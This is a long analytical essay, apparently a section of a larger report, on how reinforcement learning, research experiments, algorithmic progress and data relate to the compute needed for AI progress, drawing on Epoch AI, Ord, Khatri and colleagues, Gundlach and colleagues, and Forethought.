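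Training programs usually sample a fixed number of attempts at each problem. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses groups of 16. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The program scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, it scores +0.9375 and each failure scores −0.0625. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every score is zero and the group contributes nothing to the gradient.

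The table shows the probability that a group of 16 attempts gives any gradient, which is $1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$. The last column shows the most information, in bits, that the outcome of one attempt can provide. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

| Success rate | Attempts per success | Groups that give a gradient | Bits per attempt, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
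| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.6% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 100 | 15% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 10 | 81% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 2 | over 99.9% | 1 |
| 99% | about 1 | 15% | 0.08 |

Problems that are too easy waste compute much as problems that are too hard do. Khatri and colleagues removed groups of answers that gave no gradient from each batch, and permanently dropped any problem that the model had solved at least 90% of the time. Each change improved the final result when tested separately. Only dropping problems saves compute on writing answers, because the answers in a removed group have already been written.

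The compute needed also depends on when the reward arrives. Suppose a task needs ten correct steps in a row and the model gets each one right half the time. If the model learns only at the end whether it succeeded, it needs an average of 1,024 full attempts per success. If a checker marks every step and the model can retry from the last correct one, the model needs an average of only 20 single-step attempts. The network and its optimiser are the same in both cases. Many tasks have no such checker, so they resemble hidden parity.

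### Information per operation

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares reinforcement learning with next-token prediction. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each token of text. Accounting for how common each token is lowers the figure to about 11 bits, and Ord puts it at about 3 bits once the model can predict most of what comes next.

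A task that the model either passes or fails gives at most one bit of information per attempt. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens for each problem from AIME, a mathematics competition, and an updated version used about 23,000, so both gained less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. Ord guesses that an attempt at a software task that takes people an hour or more uses about a million tokens. By these figures, a token of text carries about 30,000 times as much information as a token of reinforcement learning on mathematics, and about 3 million times as much as a token of reinforcement learning on the software tasks.

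Ord points out that these are upper limits, and a model may learn far less from either source. Scoring partial success could provide more than one bit per attempt. Some bits are much more useful than others. The exact wording of a careless forum comment takes many bits to specify and helps with almost nothing, but it is usually useful to know whether a proof is correct. If a model already has the skills it needs and only has to learn which of 1,000 approaches to use, ten bits are enough.

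Bits are therefore a poor proxy for compute. Hidden parity also shows this, since a few examples identify the answer but training takes far more compute than so few examples would suggest. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) was written by someone who at first agreed with Ord's reasoning but then struggled to reconcile it with how well reinforcement learning kept working on language models.

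Ord's own explanation is that the shortage of information limits how broadly a model learns. Next-token prediction teaches a model a little about thousands of subjects that developers didn't target, while reinforcement learning makes it much better at the tasks they chose. He cites DeepMind's Atari agents, which became superhuman at single games but usually got worse at learning one game after training on another. This seems plausible, but counting bits can't test it, because it is a hypothesis about what models learn.

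### A curve with a ceiling

Scaling experiments are better evidence of how much compute reinforcement learning can use. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on theirs, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They set aside 1,000 problems and measured the pass rate on them, the share of attempts that were correct, every 100 steps. For a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, the pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

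$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. Khatri and colleagues fitted curves with the same ceiling to all their recipes and got a $B$ of 2.01 for the best one, ScaleRL. With $B = 2$, a run makes 50% of the possible gain by $C_{\text{mid}}$, 80% by twice that compute, 94% by four times and 98% by eight times.

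Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, scales very differently from reinforcement learning, because every tenfold increase in compute removes about the same share of the remaining reducible loss. Part of the difference arises because reinforcement learning is measured by pass rate, which can't exceed 100%. Still, reinforcement learning on one model and one set of problems soon reaches a point where more compute hardly helps. This fits poorly with the idea that training can make use of whatever compute is available.

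When Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, it also closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000. They got a similar result for a larger mixture-of-experts model when they extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000.

A developer who wants to spend more has to raise the ceiling. The table lists some of the changes that Khatri and colleagues tested.

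| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Newer loss functions | Higher ceiling |
| Output limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| Larger batches | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| Larger model | Much higher ceiling |
| Writing attempts continuously instead of in rounds | Reaches a similar ceiling with less compute |
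| Different ways of normalising the scores | Little difference |

The larger model beat the smaller one's best result with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. That gives developers a reason to keep building larger models even if their main interest is reinforcement learning.

The gain from more precise arithmetic shows that a ceiling may have little to do with the problem itself. The program that writes the attempts and the program that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Training relies on the ratio between the two, which rounding errors in the last layer distorted. The effect depended on the rest of the recipe, however. When Khatri and colleagues started from ScaleRL and undid one change at a time, most versions ended near the same ceiling and differed mainly in efficiency. Going back to an older loss function lowered $B$ from 2.01 to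 1.77. If $C_{\text{mid}}$ stayed the same, that version would need about 16% more compute to reach 90% of the possible gain, a difference of the same order as the smaller reductions in compute from better optimisers.

### Ord's ten-thousandfold estimate

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, Ord is pessimistic about the returns to scaling. He estimates from benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models that using 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as using 100 times more for inference, when the trained model answers questions.

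Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) traces the estimate to two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score on AIME from about 20% to about 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to about 66%. Ord treats the second slope as half the first, so the same improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute. The scores imply that going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute, but the charts are too imprecise to take that figure literally. Later comparisons between o1, o3 and GPT-5 were broadly consistent with Ord's estimate.

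Developers could accept such poor returns at first because they were using very little compute for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises the total compute for training by about 9%. Once the two stages use equal compute, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training, and that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3. Ord concludes that increases of this kind will soon be impractical, and that further gains will come mostly from longer outputs.

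Epoch AI replies that the evidence is thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, and each slope is estimated from only a few points. Better methods can also change the slope. On Khatri and colleagues' mathematics problems, each tenfold increase in compute improved ScaleRL's results more than twice as much as those of GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek-R1. Those runs were too small compared with OpenAI's to give a corrected figure for frontier models, but they suggest that a slope from 2024 may not hold for reinforcement learning in general.

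Epoch AI also doubts that longer outputs will stay expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its price per token was higher, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that such costs generally fall by a factor of five to ten each year, though it warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models trained to imitate larger ones.

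A shortage of information can explain the shallow slope only if each operation provides less information as training goes on. If reinforcement learning provided a ten-thousandth as much information per operation at every scale, its curve would shift sideways by four powers of ten and keep the same slope. The information per operation could fall when developers move to longer tasks, or when the model already solves nearly all its training problems. Fresh problems of medium difficulty would help in the second case but not in the first.

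So poor returns are a reasonable conclusion about the early OpenAI models, but the case for them as a general law is weak. Ord compared successive models and training runs on public benchmarks, while the S-shaped curve from Khatri and colleagues describes one model trained on one set of problems. A series of such curves, each with a higher ceiling, could look like a single slow climb in Ord's comparison.

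### Experiments and final runs

Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference. The final training runs of the models it released cost about $500 million, or 9.6% of the research and development total. The other $4.5 billion went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

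The estimate is uncertain for two reasons. The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the end of the year. The documents also gave $1 billion as one year's share of a research compute cost spread over several years, and Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full cost $2 billion. If OpenAI spent only $1 billion, final runs would make up 12% of the total.

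The cost of GPT-4.5, the largest model in the estimate, is also uncertain. Epoch AI assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values together give $130 million, and the high values give nearly $1.2 billion. Even the higher figure is less than a quarter of the research and development total.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers. Final training runs accounted for 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Excluding MiniMax's video models lowers its share to about 12%, but this understates the true share because the total still includes research spending on video.

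These percentages are shares of spending, not of operations. Chips are idle more often during research, either between experiments or while someone fixes a failed job. Denain and Wu also assumed that chips do less useful arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning than in pre-training. Experiments could therefore account for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

More recent figures are larger but less detailed. Anthropic filed publicly for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that, of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year, at least $5.9 billion was spent on training, research and internal use, and at most 27% on serving customers. The $5.9 billion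 figure combines final training runs with experiments. OpenAI's budget has also changed a great deal since 2024, so the old split may no longer hold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion.

Experiments can use more compute than the run they prepare for. A test on a model with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the tokens takes 1% of the final run's compute. A developer with five settings to choose, and four candidate values for each, faces 1,024 combinations. Testing them all at that size would take about as much compute as ten final runs. Varying one setting at a time takes only about 16 tests, but can miss values that only work well together. The $1/p$ rule applies too. If one idea in ten survives a test at scale, and each test takes a tenth of the final run's compute, finding one good idea takes as much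 compute, on average, as the final run.

### What published ideas needed

Large research budgets don't establish that new ideas need that much compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations behind the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments and noted the hardware.

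The experiments in the Transformer paper used about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, and those for AdamW used less than half of that. Chinchilla's training run used about 15,000 times as much compute as the Transformer experiments. A quarter of the innovations used almost no training compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and needed only a short test, though some of these tests needed many chips at once. About half of the catalogued innovations would have been possible with the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half would have been possible on eight H100 chips.

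Compute requirements are rising, however. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Compute per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the increase. If the trend continues, the typical innovation of this kind will take about $10^{24}$ FLOP in 2028, more than Chinchilla's training run. But the compute used in frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 5 a year, so the published experiments are getting smaller relative to those runs.

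Barnett's counts exclude most of the compute that research uses, including failed experiments, earlier work that an innovation built on, and many of the later tests that showed it still worked in larger models. They also exclude the private innovations of the leading companies. His totals are therefore lower bounds on the compute that researchers used, but not on the compute they needed, because people with plenty of chips have little reason to use less and could often have run smaller experiments or stopped unpromising ones sooner.

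This helps reconcile his results with OpenAI's spending. Discovering an idea can take little compute even if finding out which of many ideas will work in the next large model takes a lot. A company that can copy the answer should need fewer experiments. Denain and Wu looked for this effect and found that MiniMax, which lags behind the frontier, put a larger share of its spending into final runs than OpenAI did. Z.ai also lags, but its share was close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to establish whether the effect is real.

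### What a perfect optimiser would leave

If an optimiser could find the best possible weights for any network and dataset using almost no compute, non-convexity would no longer add to the compute needed for training, but most of the search in reinforcement learning would remain. For example, a machine might have 1,000 levers, only one of which gives a reward. The expected reward is a linear function of the probabilities with which a player chooses each lever, so the problem is convex. A player who never repeats a lever still needs about 500 pulls on average to find the right one. Until then every reward is zero, so no optimiser can work out from the rewards which untried lever to favour.

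Choosing between designs doesn't become easy either. In linear regression with 30 candidate inputs, fitting any given set of inputs is a convex problem, but there are about a billion sets to choose from. One could fairly call this outer search non-convex, but premise 1 concerns a different search, over the weights of a single network. Perfect training would reduce the compute each trial needs, but developers would still have to find out which data, architecture and training problems give the most useful model.

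Non-convexity probably adds to research spending through tuning and failed runs. Khatri and colleagues first compared recipes at up to about 4,000 GPU-hours, because some of them became unstable in longer runs. A perfect optimiser would make much of this work unnecessary. The spending estimates don't separate this work from other research, so its share could be small or substantial.

Better forecasts of a run's outcome can also reduce the compute needed for the search. For their main comparisons, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicted the next 8,000 well. A developer who trusted those fits could have halved the compute used on the weaker recipes by stopping them at that point, without changing the optimiser.

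## How far progress has come from compute, algorithms and data

Language models improved greatly between 2012 and 2023. Developers used more compute every year, but they also changed the architectures, training recipes and data. Premise 5, that progress needs ever more compute, depends on how much of the improvement came from the added compute. Nobody can rerun those years with compute held fixed, so researchers estimate software progress, which is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability, and compare it with the growth in compute.

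### Estimates from past models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, gathered about 231 models from this period, along with their losses on standard texts. They took Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and let each parameter and each token become more effective over time:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{a(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{b(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $Y$ is the year a model came out, $Y_0$ is a reference year, and $a$ and $b$ are the estimated growth rates. Because training compute is proportional to $N$ times $D$, the two rates add together. If better methods double both the value of a parameter and the value of a token every 16 months, each unit of compute doubles in value every 8 months.

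*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement each year, which people usually round to 3x. The paper also found that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than algorithms had. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures: a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3x a year based on the falling prices of open models.

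The fit treats all developers as having equally good algorithms in any one year. This is clearly false and can bias the result, as Whitfill (2025) explains in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the gains from algorithms to data, so it underestimates software progress. If developers with weaker algorithms use more data to compensate, the fit overestimates software progress. In Whitfill's simulations, the true growth rate was 45% a year. The fit gave 16.5% when the correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

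The estimate may be too high. Experiments that vary the amount of data and keep the algorithms fixed give a scaling exponent for data of about 0.37, while the historical fit gave 0.04. The estimated growth rate is the yearly improvement in loss divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes the growth rate nine times too high. Because growth compounds, dividing the growth rate by nine would reduce an estimate of 3x a year to about 1.13x. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset.

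### Higher estimates from benchmarks

More recent estimates measure capability with benchmarks, and they are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

$$\text{capability} = k \ln C + b$$

where $C$ is training compute and $b$ is the quality of the software. To find $k$, they compared models of different sizes within the same Llama family, since these share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Given that value, $b$ had risen by 0.297 a year among frontier models, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year.

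The result is very sensitive to $k$. A low $k$ means that extra compute adds little capability, so more of the progress must be attributed to software. The estimate is about 4x a year using Llama 2 and about 20x using Llama 3.1. Each Llama family had only four models, and the confidence intervals across the three families run from 1x to 50x.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that catch-up algorithmic progress was 16x to 60x per year from 2023 to 2025. It fits a line to the models that were the most compute-efficient of their time. Such lines often rest on a handful of models, which can produce absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models would imply a fivefold saving every month, or about 244-million-fold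 in a year.

Benchmark-based estimates of software progress may also be too high because they count gains that have little to do with better training. Developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, and reasoning models use more compute when they answer. Some models also learn from the outputs of larger ones, whose training compute these estimates usually leave out. Too few developers publish their post-training compute for anyone to measure software progress in that stage properly.

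Anson Ho, who led the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed the evidence in a 2026 post for Epoch AI. His best guess for all of training, including post-training, was 10x a year, and he said this guess might change from one day to the next.

| Estimate | Evidence | Software progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss, 2012–2023 | About 3x |
| Whitfill's first-pass correction, applied to 3x | Scaling exponents from experiments | About 1.13x |
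| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmarks | About 6x (1x to 50x) |
| MIRI | Most compute-efficient models, 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement based on earlier estimates | 10x (80% interval 2x to 50x) |

Frontier training compute has grown about 5x a year. If software progress is 3x a year, the combined effect is equivalent to a 15x annual increase in compute. On a logarithmic scale, where factors that multiply can be added, the growth in training compute accounts for 59% of that increase. Its share falls to 41% if software progress is 10x a year, and ranges from 70% to 29% over Ho's 80% interval for software progress.

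Even on the highest estimates of software's contribution, compute has accounted for a large part of progress. But separating the two contributions this way assumes that software would have improved just as fast without the extra compute.

### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They first took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, undid one modern improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute each older version needed to reach the same loss.

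| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17x |
| Rotary position encoding instead of sinusoidal | 1.44x |
| Normalising before each layer's calculation instead of after | 1.87x |
| A simpler form of normalisation | 1.09x |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Under 1.05x |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67x |

The gains overlap, so multiplying them overstates their combined effect. Multiplying the separate figures for activation, position encoding, normalisation and schedule gives a gain of 3.55x, but undoing all four changes made a Transformer only 1.33x less efficient. For a modern Transformer compared with an LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory, the product of the separate gains was 21.7x and the measured gain was 7.9x.

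Some improvements were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research: 2x for mixture-of-experts, up to 3x for better data and about 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. These bring the total to only about 76x, whereas the estimate that compute needs halve every eight months implies about 22,000x over the same period.

The missing factor seems to come mostly from gains that grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted the reducible loss to a power of compute. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. An LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to $C^{0.093/0.067}$, or about $C^{1.39}$, to match a Transformer trained with compute $C$. The Transformer's advantage grows as $C^{0.39}$, or about 2.4 times for every tenfold increase in compute. Extrapolating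 to the compute typical of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives an advantage of about 77x.

The second scale-dependent gain came from dividing compute differently between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models, but Hoffmann and colleagues later showed that parameters and data should grow together. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the compute saved by the newer rule grows with scale, from a factor of about 1.2 at $10^{20}$ FLOP to 3.7 at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ and 7 at $10^{23}$. The formula uses the scaling-law constants that Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. It also assumes that developers would otherwise have kept following the older rule, and it isn't clear how many ever did.

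Gundlach and colleagues assumed a 2023 budget of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, which follows the trend for notable models and is about a fortieth of Chinchilla's compute. At that scale, they attribute a gain of 352x to the Transformer, 3.7x to a better split between parameters and data, and 2.6x to everything else. These multiply to about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. The Transformer and the better split account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, the gain from all software progress since 2012 might be only 20x, less than the gain from cheaper hardware over a decade.

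This supports premise 5 better than it supports the reasoning behind it. Developers needed growing compute to get most of the Transformer's benefit, but training is non-convex for both LSTMs and Transformers, so non-convexity alone can't explain why one scales better. Part of the LSTM's disadvantage may still be a search problem, because the gradient has to pass back through a long chain of steps. The gain from the better split came from correcting a planning error and had nothing to do with search.

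The optimiser comparison is the more direct test of search. Gundlach and colleagues found nearly the same scaling exponent for SGD and AdamW, so SGD wasted a roughly constant share of its compute as scale increased. Their result conflicts with the study of very small Transformers at constant learning rates, in which AdamW's exponent was four times as large as SGD's. Gundlach and colleagues' result is more credible because they tuned the learning rate for each model size, although they had trouble keeping SGD stable.

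### Weaknesses of the extrapolation

None of these models had more than 30 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than $10^{17}$ FLOP. Reaching the 2023 budget meant extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. The fits are very tight, but over that distance a small error in the slope greatly changes the estimate. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction and kept the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

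Unequal tuning is a less visible problem. Researchers spent years working out how to scale Transformers, but few have studied how to scale LSTMs. Better settings for large LSTMs could narrow the gap between the scaling exponents of the two architectures, much as careful tuning of AdamW reduced the apparent lead of newer optimisers.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar pattern from a separate project. On a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5x. Josephson estimates the gains from methods that need large amounts of compute at 10x to 50x or more. The comparison is weakened because his team classified most methods by reading earlier papers, without testing them at several scales.

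The list of scale-dependent changes may be too short. Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain from mixture-of-experts as a constant 2x, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies in which the gain over dense models kept growing with compute. The gain was 7x at $10^{22}$ FLOP in one study and 20x at only $10^{20}$ FLOP in the other, so its size is still very uncertain.

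#### The choice of baseline

When gains depend on scale, software progress has no single rate, because the rate depends on the baseline used to measure it. Suppose developers stop inventing anything and only train larger mixture-of-experts Transformers every year. Their compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with scale. Their gain over a dense Transformer stays at 2x, if the estimate of a constant gain is right, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

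Both measurements are correct, but only the LSTM comparison looks like a steady stream of new ideas. A forecaster who extrapolates from that comparison and adds the growth in compute may be assuming inventions that nobody has made. They would also badly misjudge progress if compute stopped growing, since the 63% would disappear along with the larger runs.

### The contribution of data

Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on a fixed collection of text, which makes it hard to measure the benefit of better training data. For example, a model can improve at mathematics because its developers trained it on more worked solutions, even if it gets no better at predicting ordinary web pages.

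In an experiment published in September 2026, researchers separated the effects of algorithms and data by combining seven model recipes with seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from a small collection of pages linked on Reddit to UltraFineWeb, which a trained classifier had filtered. Because loss isn't comparable across datasets, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, the newest data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

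Changing data and recipes together gave a measured gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years, whereas multiplying their separate gains would give 44x. So the improvements seem to overlap, as the separate changes to the Transformer did. Even the joint gain is far below 3x a year, which would have amounted to 729x.

The comparison begins in 2019, after the move to the Transformer, so it leaves out the largest architectural gain. Its small compute budget also favours data improvements, because a small model has little capacity to spare and so benefits from careful filtering. A large model can learn from a much bigger and messier collection, and Forethought cites a paper in which filtering became harmful once there was enough compute. The main benefit of newer recipes may be that they keep large runs from failing, which a test at $10^{19}$ FLOP does not measure.

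Ho also finds the case for data plausible because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are not very different as algorithms, yet DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more compute-efficient if efficiency improved 10x a year. He credits Beren Millidge with the best argument that data explains much of the difference, which is that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about.

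Synthetic data can also make progress look less dependent on compute than it is. Researchers made DistilBERT by training a smaller network to imitate the language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. Such progress can reduce the compute in the final run but still depend on a larger model trained earlier.

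### Progress without larger training runs

The obvious objection to premise 5 is that the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates from this that software progress is 2x to 5x a year. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. These comparisons show that the compute needed for a given capability is not fixed.

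Reductions in the compute needed to match an existing model are weaker evidence about whether the frontier can advance without more compute. A developer who is catching up knows that the capability is possible, can often copy the method and may be able to train on a stronger model's outputs. A developer trying to reach a capability for the first time has none of these advantages. Even if software progress cut the compute needed to match last year's best model tenfold, next year's best model could still require a larger training run.

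#### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is a better counterexample because it did advance the frontier. OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier, although the company has published neither figure. On Ho and colleagues' combined benchmark scale, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65 at its high reasoning setting. At their average value of $k$, that gap corresponds to about 28 times as much training compute.

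Much of that gain probably came from letting the model reason at length before answering and from reinforcement learning. Developers could scale up reinforcement learning cheaply only while it was a small part of training. A comparison of training runs also leaves out the extra compute the model used per answer to reach the high score, and the experiments that went into developing it.

GPT-5 is therefore a counterexample to the strict version of premise 5, that every advance at the frontier takes a larger training run. The weaker claim, that a decade of such advances would take larger runs, could still be true.

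#### What people need in order to learn

People learn language from far less text than models do. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words by the age of 20. Chinchilla trained on roughly 5,000 times as much text. So there must be a learning method that is much more data-efficient than gradient descent on web pages, or that makes better use of other kinds of experience.

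The method would not necessarily save compute. A common guess, which could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, is that the brain does the equivalent of $10^{15}$ operations a second. At that rate, it does about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations in 20 years, which is close to Chinchilla's training compute. A person becomes more capable than Chinchilla with that much computation, but also starts with a brain shaped by evolution and learns from sight, touch and action as well as words. The comparison is therefore good evidence that today's methods waste data, but weak evidence about how much compute they waste.

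### If compute stopped growing

A freeze on compute would affect progress in at least two ways. Training runs would stop getting larger, so the advantage of scale-dependent methods over the ones they replaced would stop growing. Researchers would also have a fixed supply of chips for experiments.

Forethought used an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures to estimate how freezing the size of training runs would affect efficiency gains. Between 2017 and 2025, methods became about 21,400 times more efficient when measured along the actual growth in compute, but only 155 times more efficient with compute held at $10^{18}$ FLOP. With training runs frozen at that size, the compute needed for a given result halved about every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of this smaller gain came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

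A freeze today would come at a much higher level of compute, which makes the historical comparison hard to apply. Researchers could test a new method at a scale where its advantage was already large, and some of the best methods for that scale may still be undiscovered. Forethought accepts that, for this reason, scale dependence could raise or lower a forecast of progress under a freeze. The past rate of progress still seems a poor guide, because much of that progress came from growth in compute, which the freeze would stop.

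#### A limit on the speed of research

Economists have a standard formula for production with two inputs that can only partly replace each other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research:

$$V = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

$V$ is the speed of software progress, $K$ is the compute available for research, and $L$ is the amount of research labour, whether from people or AI systems. All three equal 1 today. The weight on compute, $\alpha$, is 0.5, and $\rho$ describes how easily labour can replace compute. If $\rho$ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other.

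If compute stays at 1 and labour grows without limit, then for negative $\rho$ the term $L^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero and the speed approaches $\alpha^{1/\rho}$. For $\rho = -0.2$ this limit is $0.5^{-5} = 32$, so even unlimited numbers of brilliant AI researchers could make progress only about 30 times faster than today. The table shows how the limit depends on $\rho$.

| $\rho$ | Speed with 10x the labour | With 1,000x | With unlimited labour |
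|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4x | 4.9x | 6x |
| −0.2 | 2.8x | 10x | 32x |
| −0.1 | 3.0x | 18x | 1,024x |
| 0 | 3.2x | 32x | No limit |

The choice of $\rho$ hardly matters for the first tenfold increase in labour, but it matters a great deal for later increases. The limit depends just as strongly on $\alpha$, the weight on compute. With $\rho = -0.2$, the limit is 6x if $\alpha$ is 0.7 and about 410x if $\alpha$ is 0.3. A limit of "about 30x" is an illustration, because nobody has measured $\rho$ or $\alpha$ for AI research.

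Epoch AI used a value of −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing, to argue that a shortage of compute would soon stop any acceleration from software alone. Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that such values apply to AI. The economic studies mostly observed the ratio of labour to capital changing by about a factor of two, so applying them to a millionfold increase is a huge extrapolation. They counted additional workers, not smarter or faster ones. Studies over longer periods also tend to find values closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whatever they have plenty of.

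The main objection is that researchers need compute only to run experiments, and if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest training runs are informative, and that more efficient algorithms don't reduce the compute these need. Forethought answers that over the past ten years the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer such experiments were possible, yet software progress didn't slow down.

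Josephson thinks this answer doesn't account for how much the meaning of "small" has changed. An experiment on a few hundred modern chips is small compared with a frontier run, but it uses far more compute than researchers had a few years ago. If the absolute size of an experiment is what matters, we can't infer from the past decade, when experiments kept growing, what would happen if they stopped. This objection seems right, so the historical evidence can't settle the dispute.

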